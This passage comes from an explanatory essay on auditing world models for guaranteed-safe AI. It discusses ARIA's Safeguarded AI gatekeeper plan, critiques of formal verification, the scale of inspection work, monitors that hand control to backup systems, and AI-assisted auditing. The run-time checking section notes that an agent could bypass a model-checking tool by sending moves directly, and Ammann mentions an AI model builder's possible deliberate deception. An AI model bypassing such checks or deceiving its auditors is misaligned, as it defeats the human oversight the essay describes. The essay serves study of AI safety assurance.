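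The formula suits errors that can newly arise at each step, such as a passing disturbance that the model leaves out, but a wrong distribution is there from the start. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model's distribution has the wrong tail, the bound becomes 0.9 × (1 − ε)^n, and reducing ε cannot raise it above 0.9. It therefore makes sense for auditors to state their doubt about the model's structure separately from the error rate per step.

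### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if developers managed to build it. A probabilistic causal model (levels 2 and 3) describes what causes what and with what probability, so it can predict the effects of actions. The last column gives the main task left to an auditor at each level.

| Level | World model | What an auditor has to check |
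|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code | There is no model to inspect |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by people |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, "fully audited by human domain experts" | Everything in the models |
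| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws and the conditions under which they hold |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

At level 2, the auditor checks how much credence the learned system gives to models people already have, without reading the models it generated. Suppose the company's engineers have a model in which a fault on a neighbouring line diverts its load onto this one, and they consider it 20% likely to be right. If the system gives that model a credence of 0.1%, it puts almost no weight on a danger the engineers know about. A credence of 20% would pass the test, but the other 80% may belong to models nobody has read. The test takes little work because it uses existing models, but for the same reason it can't find a mistake in a model that no person has thought of.

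Level 3 requires people to read the world model itself. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending partly on how thoroughly people audit it. More thorough auditing can therefore raise a program from level 2 to level 3 without any change to its code.

The definition of level 3 doesn't set a procedure or a detection rate for a full audit. If a "full" audit of a world model missed as many errors as Brodeur and colleagues' expert teams did, the model's level would be weak evidence of its safety. A developer could make the term measurable by planting errors and setting a detection rate that the auditors must reach. Level 3 also allows a distribution over many models, in which case the experts would have to audit every model with enough weight to affect the guarantee.

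At level 4, a sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed physics could do. For example, it might give only a temperature that a wire can never exceed. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed to build and verify such models. Level 5 uses no world model, but few claims about physical harm are true in every possible world.

In one system, developers can combine strict models of the equipment with weaker models of the people who use it. An auditor then has to find out which parts of the guarantee depend on the weaker models.

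### Keeping the models readable

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as probabilistic programs. This could scale well because the AI does most of the modelling, though they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. The programs may also be readable by default if the language model learned from code that people wrote. But Karwowski and colleagues' "regularisation" example shows that familiar-looking code can hide what a program does.

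Another proposal favours models that a system can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. The power-line program might become "yearly peaks follow a bell curve around a fixed typical value". If a translator given only that sentence returned a program with a growth term, the new program would not match the sentence.

A successful round trip can still be misleading. If the sentence were "yearly peaks vary around a typical value", a language model might default to the normal distribution and restore the original program exactly, even though the sentence doesn't specify a distribution. Using a different language model to turn the sentence back into a program would make this less likely, but two models can share the same default.

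Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose representing behaviour as a set of possibilities without probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every possibility in the set.

Suppose the owner of a new data centre can draw up to 20 MW through the line. A builder who thinks the full load is unlikely might give it a 5% probability and give 95% to no extra load. Under the normal model, the yearly chance of an overload is 1 in 740 with the full load, so the average is about 1 in 15,000 and the line passes. That result depends on the 5%, for which there may be no evidence.

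With nondeterminism, the model allows any load from 0 to 20 MW, and the proof fails because the line isn't safe enough at 20 MW. If the range stopped at 12 MW, the proof would succeed, since the chance of an overload is about 1 in 14,000 even at 12 MW. The auditor would then only have to check whether the data centre can ever draw more than that. A circuit breaker could enforce the 12 MW limit, but no device could ensure that a 5% probability is correct. The drawback of nondeterminism is that less can be proved as the range widens.

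### How ARIA's plan changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is an attempt to put these ideas into practice. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, wrote the programme's 2024 thesis. It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits, and described three tasks for AI:

1. Build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and help people write the safety specification.
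2. Search for proofs that an autonomous system meets the specification.
3. Train an autonomous system whose behaviour is easy to verify.

In that plan, AI systems would draw on scientific papers, data and conversations with experts to propose changes to the world model, and people would review every change. Because the guarantee would assume that the model is true, the thesis calls for teams of people to audit it. Both people and proof software would therefore have to be able to read the modelling language.

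The plan limited the AI systems that write models to roughly human ability, but allowed those that search for proofs to be far more capable. A small, verified program can check a finished proof regardless of how an AI found it, but no such program can check whether a model matches the world.

Dalrymple also set conditions for the first applications. Scientists should already understand the subject and be able to measure it, and the difficulty should come mainly from the number of interacting parts. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. These conditions spare auditors from disputes over unsettled science, but the models can still be large.

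ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work, and its *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* set a deadline of 1 October 2025. By late November, ARIA had cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the programme wanted to fund seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA would probably not have selected any of the applicants.

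Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, set out the new plan in version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. Ammann moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. The programme also stopped seeking international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, because such agreement had become less likely to come in time. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

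The specialised AI for building world models was dropped when the award was cancelled. Scientific modelling of subjects such as climate and epidemics remains a possible application, but the aim there is to make models more formal and easier to audit, not to certify autonomous systems. Ammann suggests that verification in these fields may have to test consistency instead of correctness. An auditor could then learn that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict one another, but would still have to judge whether they describe the disease accurately.

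Ammann writes that, as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Once software checks every proof, mistakes in the reasoning no longer get through, but people still have to find the mistakes in what the proof assumes, including the world model.

The new tools should show auditors edge cases, counterexamples, hidden assumptions and the sources of particular choices. After deployment, they should also compare new observations with the model. Ammann hopes that a small team of people could then oversee a much larger number of AI agents. The 2024 plan had people review every change, whereas the new tools would direct them to the parts that most need attention. Auditors who check only those parts would depend on the tools to identify what matters.

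The start-up HASH leads the work on how people and AI collaborate. Its tools include:

- Brunch, for writing and auditing formal models and specifications
- Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes with several things happening at once
- hgres, a database that tracks where its contents came from and how they changed over time.

HASH's chief executive and chief technology officer also led a project on medicine supply chains. According to ARIA, their team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. HASH describes what its tools do, but reports no test of whether they help auditors find more errors. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a model and checking whether auditors find more of them with the tools than without.

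ARIA also lists 22 theory projects. According to its *Funded projects*, they are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In April 2026 two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published work on combining Lyapunov functions, which are certificates that a system is stable. If certificates for separate parts can be combined into one for the whole, auditors may be able to examine a large model in pieces.

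### Does the model have to match the world?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a world model good enough to support a guarantee. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified that the software of the Mars lander Perseverance would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

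Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and possibly some things that can't. The data centre's range of 0 to 12 MW is also a sound overapproximation, as long as the circuit breaker works.

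Dickson considers a proposal for machines that provably cannot make harmful DNA, and argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

Ammann replies that answering a narrower question would be enough. To rule out infection, scientists could check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. They would compare each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, and reject any virus that might get in. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

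That makes the modelling problem much smaller, but the auditor then has to judge whether the narrower question covers every serious danger. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a human cell. A valid proof about viral entry could fail to address this route.

Dickson also points out that a physical simulation needs accurate data about its starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann accepts that exact predictions would need such data, but argues that a limit on one variable often doesn't. For example, the company can rely on the circuit breaker without knowing what each computer in the data centre is doing.

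*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that if some programs have a dangerous behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can block every program that has it and let all the others through. The theorem still allows sound overapproximation, which blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. Ammann accepts this kind of error. The auditor has to make sure that the system blocks every dangerous program, and its users have to decide whether it permits enough to be useful.

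In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and says he would rather spend that time examining the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both sides therefore accept that people have to examine the assumptions. How much it helps to write them down depends on how many errors auditors can find in them.

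Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a dangerous system's knowledge of the world could be spread through a network that nobody can read, so its success would not show that people could audit an accurate world model.

### What can a monitor catch?

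Proponents don't rely on the audit alone. In Ammann's reply, a monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup system if the two disagree. A critic commenting on the reply supports monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection applies to an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on the world model, it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong.

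Ammann also suggests proving safety for only a few steps at a time. In one design, the verifier confirms that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next two steps. With an ε of 0.001, the bound for two steps is 0.998. But over 1,000 steps, the company would rely on 500 such proofs in a row, and the bound for the whole period would still be 0.37. Shorter proofs help with model errors only if the monitor detects an error before it causes harm. The monitor could detect steadily growing demand, but probably not an error in the tail of the model's distribution, because the first unusual reading might be the overload itself.

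The machine being monitored must also be the one the proof describes. Dickson asks how a buyer could know this about a DNA synthesiser, which might have hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Version 2.0 of ARIA's thesis still lists the link between a proof and the system it describes as a problem that needs further work.

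### Will AI make the modelling easier?

In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help with the harder work of modelling and specification. AI now does help with proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The world in those proofs is mainly a processor carrying out instructions, and engineers have written rules for how it should behave, but there are no comparable rules for a heatwave or the owner of a data centre.

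Dickson's doubts about modelling look weaker now that AI builders routinely propose and revise probabilistic programs. But faster builders also give auditors more to read. Ammann advises against fully automating world modelling because the builder's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the model. Instead, experts should write the models with AI assistance, and people should ideally be able to audit all of the result.

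### Can anyone model people?

Dickson doubts that a world model could show whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation. The person who receives it might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to model. A true statement can also mislead people when it is taken out of context, which makes the specification hard to write.

Ammann largely concedes this point. The framework suits systems that scientists understand well and in which small differences don't grow into large ones, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A model may still work when many people's actions average out, as in a city's demand for electricity.

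A critic responding to Ammann finds proponents inconsistent because they describe narrow, well-understood uses when they argue that the framework is feasible, but broad dangers from advanced AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann's target includes AI systems that could exploit human psychology, and another critic asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of that. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together reduce the danger, for example by protecting critical infrastructure from a hostile AI system.

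A world model can leave human behaviour open instead of predicting it, but this doesn't always produce a useful proof. A circuit breaker limits what the data centre's owner can do, but nothing similar limits what a person might do after reading a chatbot's advice. If the model allows every possible reaction, some will be harmful, and the verifier can't prove the advice safe. If the model leaves some reactions out, the auditor has to explain why nobody will have them.

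## How does the work of auditing grow from one dataset to a whole environment?

The five-line program describes the load on one power line. For a guarantee about its AI controller, the grid company would need a model of everything the controller can affect, including customers' demand, power stations and neighbouring lines, and of the weather that acts on them. An auditor would have more code to read and would also have to check how the model's parts affect one another.

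### How long are AI-written environment models?

So far, AI systems have written environment models mainly for games and simulated software. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which combines code with learned probabilities, describes an earlier builder called WorldCoder. WorldCoder records what happens when it acts, and a language model revises a Python program until the program reproduces every recorded change. The method is meant for deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

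*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared its system with WorldCoder on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and dodges skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World wrote hundreds of small programs, totaling more than 4,000 lines, from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames. A planner using this model was the only method in the comparison to reach the key. But the model correctly predicted the next observation for only 31% of random test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. *Mind-Studio* (2026) later reported a score of 48.7% on its own measure of prediction for this game, on which PoE-World scored 0.3%.

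In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the written rules of board and card games, along with some recorded play, into Python code. A standard search program then used the code to choose moves. In 9 of 10 games, the search program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested coding agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where agents must work out each game's rules by playing. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, kept an executable model of each game and had tools to check it against every recorded level attempt. It completed all 183 levels in fewer than half the actions people needed. At the highest reasoning setting, an agent that had to keep only a written description also completed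 every level, at about 30% of the token cost. Strong builders may therefore have little need for an executable model, so a company that wants to audit one should ask for it.

Longer programs are already cheap to produce. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments for training AI agents, each imitating an application such as an online shop or travel site. The environments average 1,985 lines and cost about 57 cents each. Two language models reviewed 100 of them; one reported bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, though many of the bugs may affect only unusual inputs.

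Scientific simulators written by people can be longer still. John Carmack, a programmer who helped prepare Imperial College London's epidemic simulator CovidSim for release, described the original as a single file of about 15,000 lines. Global climate models can have hundreds of thousands of lines. AI systems can now write programs at least as long as CovidSim's original file, since Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own.

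### How many hours would an inspection take?

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) analysed detailed work records from 35 industrial software projects. In an avionics organisation, peer inspections covered 214 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects present. Developers at the same organisation who reviewed their own code covered 709 lines an hour and found 14%. In a second organisation, inspections covered only 64 lines an hour and found about 65%.

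The avionics figures compare different kinds of review, so speed may not explain the whole gap. But *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found that review speed mattered even after accounting for developers' ability. Individual code reviews found more than half of the defects at 200 lines an hour or fewer. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites an older study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, but in only 0.8% at 750.

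The table applies Nichols's two inspection rates to programs of different lengths.

| Program | Lines | Hours at 214 lines an hour | Hours at 64 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge | Under 100 | Under 0.5 | Under 1.6 |
| A 1,000-line model | 1,000 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Average environment from Wang and colleagues | 1,985 | 9.3 | 31 |
| PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge | Over 4,000 | Over 18 | Over 62 |
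| CovidSim before its release | About 15,000 | 70 | 234 |
| A million-line model | 1,000,000 | 4,700 | 15,600 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, one person would need 3 to 10 years to inspect the million lines. Inspecting all 1,000 of Wang and colleagues' environments would take 6 to 19 years, although they cost about $570 to write.

These estimates are probably too low for probabilistic models. At 214 lines an hour, an auditor would spend less than a minute and a half on the five-line power-line program, which is hardly enough time to consider whether yearly peaks have a heavier tail than the normal distribution. Ordinary reviews may not reach questions this deep. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should take over inspection from people, cites a study at Microsoft that found reviews there did not catch deep logic errors.

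Many errors would also remain after all those hours. If the million lines contained 100 serious errors and an inspection found 68% of them, 32 would be left. A second inspection of the same quality would double the hours and leave about 10, provided that the errors the first team missed were no harder than the others for the second team to find.

### Errors between modules

Suppose the million-line model consists of 200 modules, each with its own job, such as predicting demand in one district. If each module's audit has an independent 1% chance of missing a serious error, the chance that none of them misses one is

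0.99^200 ≈ 13%

To raise the chance of a clean result to 95%, the company would have to cut the chance of a missed error in each module to about 1 in 3,900. To show with 95% confidence that its auditors were that good, it would need about 11,700 test audits without a miss. If the auditors share a blind spot, their misses are not independent, so the chance of a clean result may be higher than 13%, but one misunderstanding could leave the same error in dozens of modules.

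Auditing every module separately would still leave the connections between them unchecked. The 200 modules form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs. Spending half an hour on each pair would take 9,950 hours, more than twice as long as reading the million lines at the faster rate. The modules also form about 1.3 million possible groups of three.

The connection between two modules can be wrong even if both modules are right. Suppose the load on the power line exceeds 140 MW on 1% of days. The line can also carry less power in hot weather, and on 1% of days its limit falls to 140 MW. If the model draws the load and the limit independently, both happen on one day in 10,000. But if the same heatwaves cause both, they could happen together on one day in 100. An auditor who checked each module only against its own data would not find this error.

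### What did checking CovidSim establish?

Imperial College London used CovidSim in March 2020 for a study known as Report 9. According to the University of Cambridge, the model suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing to slow the spread of COVID-19, and people have cited it as a main reason for the lockdown that followed. The Imperial group did not immediately publish its code.

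Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge neuroscientist, then examined a reworked version for CODECHECK, a project that reruns the code behind scientific papers. DAMTP, Cambridge's department of applied mathematics, reports that Eglen re-ran all the simulations on its high-performance computer with help from a colleague. The certificate, which CODECHECK (2020) published that May, confirms that he could reproduce the results of Report 9, but he did not review the epidemiology.

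In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021), Edeling and colleagues varied the model's 940 parameters. They identified 19 to which its predictions were most sensitive, and found that the model could magnify uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. The model also described observed data poorly, so they concluded that uncertainty about its structure needed study too.

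Eglen's result doesn't conflict with that of Edeling and colleagues. Eglen kept the inputs fixed and confirmed that the code produced the published numbers, while they varied the inputs and measured how much the numbers changed. Neither check amounts to reading the program and judging each assumption in it.

Agreement with observed deaths would not have shown that the model was right either. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) varied four uncertain assumptions in a different epidemic model. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people. An auditor could accept any of these combinations as a description of past deaths, but could not use that agreement to approve a forecast that depends on immunity.

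### Dividing a model into modules

If each of the 200 modules exchanges information with only four others, an auditor has 400 connections to check instead of 19,900. For this to work, each module needs an interface that states the quantities it accepts and produces, with their units, time scales and permitted ranges. Software can check most of these and could catch, for example, a module that passes hourly averages to one that expects momentary peaks.

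The heatwave error would pass such a check, because both modules use the right units and stay within their ranges. To catch it, an interface would also have to state which outside causes a module's output depends on. The company could then require the load and the line's limit to use the temperature from the same weather module. But someone first has to realise that temperature affects both.

PoE-World shows another difficulty. Each of its small programs describes one rule, such as what happens when the player touches a skull, and a person could read it in a minute. The model's predictions, however, come from multiplying the programs' probabilities together, each raised to the power of a weight θ that the system fits to data:

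p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ × p₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

Suppose one program gives an 80% chance that the player moves left and a 20% chance that the player stays still, while another gives 30% and 70%. If both weights are 1, the combined chance of moving left is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. If the second program's weight rises to 2, the chance falls to 42%, even though neither program's text has changed. An auditor therefore has to consider all the programs that predict the same quantity, and their weights, together. The auditor can read programs that don't predict that quantity later, because they don't affect it.

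### Reusing audited modules

A company could also save work by building its model from modules that auditors have already approved. If 150 of the 200 modules came from an audited library, only 50 would need a new audit, a reduction of 75%. The number of connections to check would fall by only 56%, even if the library's auditors had checked all 11,175 pairs among the 150 modules, because 8,725 pairs would include a new module.

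Current AI builders rarely work this way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, describes world models written in code as reusable but notes that builders construct them separately for each environment. Wang and colleagues found that no function in any of their 1,000 environments duplicated a function in another. They wanted variety because it trains AI agents better, but an auditor who had approved one environment's code could not carry that approval over to the next.

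An approval also applies only to the use the auditor had in mind. A weather module that is good enough for forecasting average demand may underestimate how long extreme heatwaves last. PoE-World's programs transferred to a rearranged version of Montezuma's Revenge, where the planner again reached the key, but that version used kinds of objects the system had already seen. The result is therefore weak evidence that the programs would work in unfamiliar conditions.

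### Choosing what to read first

A sensitivity analysis can also help an auditor decide where to spend time, because it shows which parts of a model affect the conclusion most. For CovidSim, that could mean tracing the sources of 19 parameters before looking at the other 921.

Testing parameters one at a time can overlook those that matter only in combination. For CovidSim, testing each parameter alone takes about 940 runs, while testing every pair would take more than 440,000. Researchers use sampling methods to avoid trying every combination, but no method can vary a factor that the model leaves out.

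The ranking also depends on what the auditor measures. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World extra rules that exclude physically impossible scenes. Removing them lowered prediction accuracy on Montezuma's Revenge only from 31% to 30%, but the planner then succeeded in two of nine attempts instead of five. An auditor who ranked the model's parts by their effect on prediction accuracy would have put these rules near the bottom.

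Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how the choice of test situations can hide an important rule. In a small board game, a tiebreak rule decided the winner when a game reached its move limit. It decided about half of the games between competent players but only 2.5% of games with random moves. A language model that had not been told the rule wrote a program without it. If a test uses N random games and the rule matters in a share r of them, the chance that the test never exercises the rule is

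(1 − r)^N

With r = 0.025, the chance that no test game involves the rule is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. Programs without the rule could therefore pass the test with a perfect score. They were also right about more than 98% of the positions that a planner considered. But a planner with an equivalent model won 40% of its games, compared with about 50% in a fair match.

The language models did not infer the rule even when shown more examples, so Aguilar Martín recommends completing the written rules instead. An auditor could follow this advice by reading the builder's instructions before its code, because the instructions are much shorter and an omission in them can affect everything the builder writes.

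Better test situations can also help. In another game, a faulty program passed 2,000 random games without a mismatch, but failed when Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a game played by a trusted planner. The grid company should therefore test its model in the situations its controller would bring about, as well as in ordinary ones. Unlike Aguilar Martín, however, it has no planner that already knows the true rules.

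### Replacing detail with a limit

A sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that can happen, can let an auditor skip most of a complex model. Suppose the power line serves three customers whose circuit breakers allow 60, 50 and 40 MW. Together they can draw at most 150 MW, which is below the line's limit of 154 MW. The auditor can check the three breakers and ignore thousands of lines of code that predict what the customers will use. But the auditor has to confirm that no other load can reach the line, for example after a fault on the neighbouring line.

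Such limits become less useful as the environment grows. If the line served 20 customers with breakers of 15 MW each, the limit would be 300 MW, and the proof would fail even if the customers never used more than 120 MW together. Safety margins also compound along a chain of modules. If 20 modules each raise an upper limit by 5%, the final limit is about 2.7 times the original (1.05^20).

*When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that policymakers gain little from more complex epidemic models, because the extra parameters add uncertainty and make the models harder to understand. That is a good reason to prefer a simple forecast, but a simple forecast can still be too low to serve as a safe limit.

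Piriyakulkij and colleagues designed PoE-World to predict more futures than the game allows, because they consider Atari games too complex to simulate perfectly. But they don't prove that its predictions include every real outcome, and its rules against impossible scenes could exclude a real event that was missing from the demonstration.

### Checking the model while it is in use

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a working tool that checks the world model at run time. The tool simulates the agent's planned moves in the model and carries them out in the real game. After each move, it compares the predicted picture with the actual one, and it stops at the first difference. This tests the model in exactly the situations the agent reaches, but the agent could bypass the tool by sending its moves straight to the game.

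The grid company would find such a check harder to use. A game can be paused while the agent repairs its model, but the grid has to keep running, so the company would need a backup system like the one Ammann proposes. A probabilistic model also predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one, so the check needs a threshold for how unlikely a reading must be to count as a mismatch.

That decision gets harder as the number of modules grows. If each of 200 modules has an hourly check with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, engineers will get about 1,750 false alarms a year, or nearly five a day. To reduce this to one a year, the company would have to set each check to react only to readings so unusual that the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 1.75 million.

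The stricter setting delays warnings of real changes. Suppose a module's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and demand suddenly rises by 20 MW. A check with the first setting would detect the change after about seven hours on average, while one with the stricter setting would take about 20 days. Checks that combine evidence from many hours can do better, but making them faster also produces more false alarms.

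### Could people read a model of the whole world?

*Research Agenda*, a plan for building standalone world models, is much more ambitious than any of these methods. It aims for a world model powerful enough to help solve problems such as AI alignment, but written in symbols that people can read. Understanding the model would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together. Its clear hierarchy would let a reader start with the general structure and go down to any detail.

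The argument for this starts from how people understand complicated things. They divide a body into organs and an organ into cells, and can usually study one part without considering all the others. According to the agenda, this is evidence that the world itself is structured this way, with the parts of a system independent of one another once its overall state is known.

The proposal is to find that structure through compression. A program would search for the shortest description of a huge dataset in a language such as Python. That description should be hierarchical, because stating shared information only once saves space. It should also avoid opaque neural networks, because including one would require spelling out all its parameters.

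Several parts of this plan don't exist yet. The agenda describes the theory of learning abstractions as well developed, but offers only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into sets from which a system could learn them. It also acknowledges that a process strong enough to produce such a model might itself be dangerous. It calls its estimate of three to five years optimistic.

Even if the plan succeeded, finding one answer in the model would be far easier than auditing the whole model. If every part had ten subparts, the sixth level would contain a million details. A reader could follow one question to the bottom by looking at about 60 descriptions, but ruling out errors everywhere would mean reading more than 1.1 million.

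Compression could also remove rules for the rare events that matter most for safety. Suppose a fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but a program without a rule for it assigns it a probability of 1 in a million. Recording each fault then takes about 10 more bits than it would with the rule. If the rule is a 20-character line of code, it takes 160 bits, so the shortest description would include it only if the data contained more than 16 such faults.

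### Which records remain manageable?

The revision history scales best of the four kinds of record. It may become the longest, but a computer can compare hashes, match the builder's log against an independent record and sort thousands of versions by their results. An auditor who has approved one version can start with what changed in the next. Ammann's planned tools would similarly check new facts without rechecking the whole database. A small change can still undermine an earlier judgement, for example if a new weather module produces longer heatwaves than the one the auditor approved.

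The work of checking where priors come from grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At one hour each, CovidSim's 940 parameters would take 940 hours, but an auditor could start with the 19 most influential. The program itself is harder to audit, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the program's length. Software can do some of the checking, and a rule that prevents a builder from adding free terms to its score works as well for a program of a million lines as for one of five.

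Modelling decisions are the hardest part of an audit to scale. Balaji and colleagues found about 18 of them in a typical analysis of one dataset. At that rate, an environment with 200 modules would contain 3,600. Even 18 decisions with two options each allow 262,144 combinations. Software can list the decisions and rerun the model with some of the alternatives, but subject experts have to judge which alternatives make sense. Some of the most important decisions may also be missing from every module's record. For example, the builders of the load and line-limit modules could each document their work fully, but neither would have a reason to mention that the model draws load and line limits independently.

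## Which parts of an audit can AI systems take over?

A person can't read thousands of modelling decisions carefully, but an AI system can go through them in hours. Someone then has to check the AI auditor's answers, so how much work it saves depends on how easily people can do that.

| What can settle the answer | Example from the power-line audit | What AI can do | What remains for the person |
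|---|---|---|---|
| A small trusted checker | Does the proof about the controller follow from the model? | Find the proof | Decide whether the proof covers the right question |
| A short look at the evidence | Does the code contradict the written account? | Find the contradiction | Confirm or dismiss it |
| No available check | Is a normal distribution acceptable for judging the 154 MW limit? | Collect evidence and alternatives | Decide |

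### Answers that a small program can check

SafeStan's compiler rules are an example of a trusted checker, because they apply in the same way whoever wrote the program. Other checkers can confirm a calculated probability. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Markov decision processes, models in which a controller chooses actions and chance determines what happens next. Large programs already calculate such probabilities, but they can contain bugs, unsound methods, rounding errors or faults in the software they rely on. A certificate is a short piece of evidence that lets a much simpler program confirm the answer.

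Suppose a simplified model describes the power line during a heatwave. When the line is in its normal state, there is a 90% chance that the heatwave ends and a 10% chance that the line becomes strained. If the controller reroutes power once the line is strained, there is a 99% chance that the line returns to normal and a 1% chance that it overloads. If the controller waits instead, there is a 98% chance that the heatwave ends and a 2% chance that the line overloads.

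An AI system claims that the chance of an overload, starting from normal, is at most 0.002 whatever the controller does. Its certificate gives each state a number: 0.002 for normal, 0.02 for strained, 1 for overloaded and 0 for the end of the heatwave. The checker confirms that no action raises this number on average:

- Normal: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which equals 0.002.
- Strained, reroute: 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.012, which is below 0.02.
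- Strained, wait: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, which equals 0.02.

An overload would take the number to 1. Since the number starts at 0.002 and never rises on average, the chance of an overload can't exceed 0.002. This bound holds however the AI system found the four numbers, and whether or not anyone trusts that system. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved their checker correct with a proof assistant. The bound still depends on the model's figures of 10%, 1% and 2%.

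### Faults that a person can confirm

Many faults have no formal checker but are easy to confirm once someone has found them. For example, if the builder reports that it withheld five of the 30 readings, but one line of its code fits the model to all 30, an auditor might need hours to find that line and a minute to confirm the contradiction.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models find contradictions of this kind. They audited benchmarks for AI agents, where each task has an instruction, a reference solution, a scoring script and a software environment. Their system, BenchGuard, gives a language model all four and asks for findings that cite the evidence. In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped validate the tasks. In one task,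 the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used.

The researchers compared AI audits with expert corrections on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. Five language models from three companies then audited all 50 tasks.

| Who had to find an issue | Issues matched exactly, out of 24 |
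|---|---|
| The best single model | 13 |
| At least one of the five models | 20 |
| At least two | 15 |
| At least three (a majority vote) | 11 |

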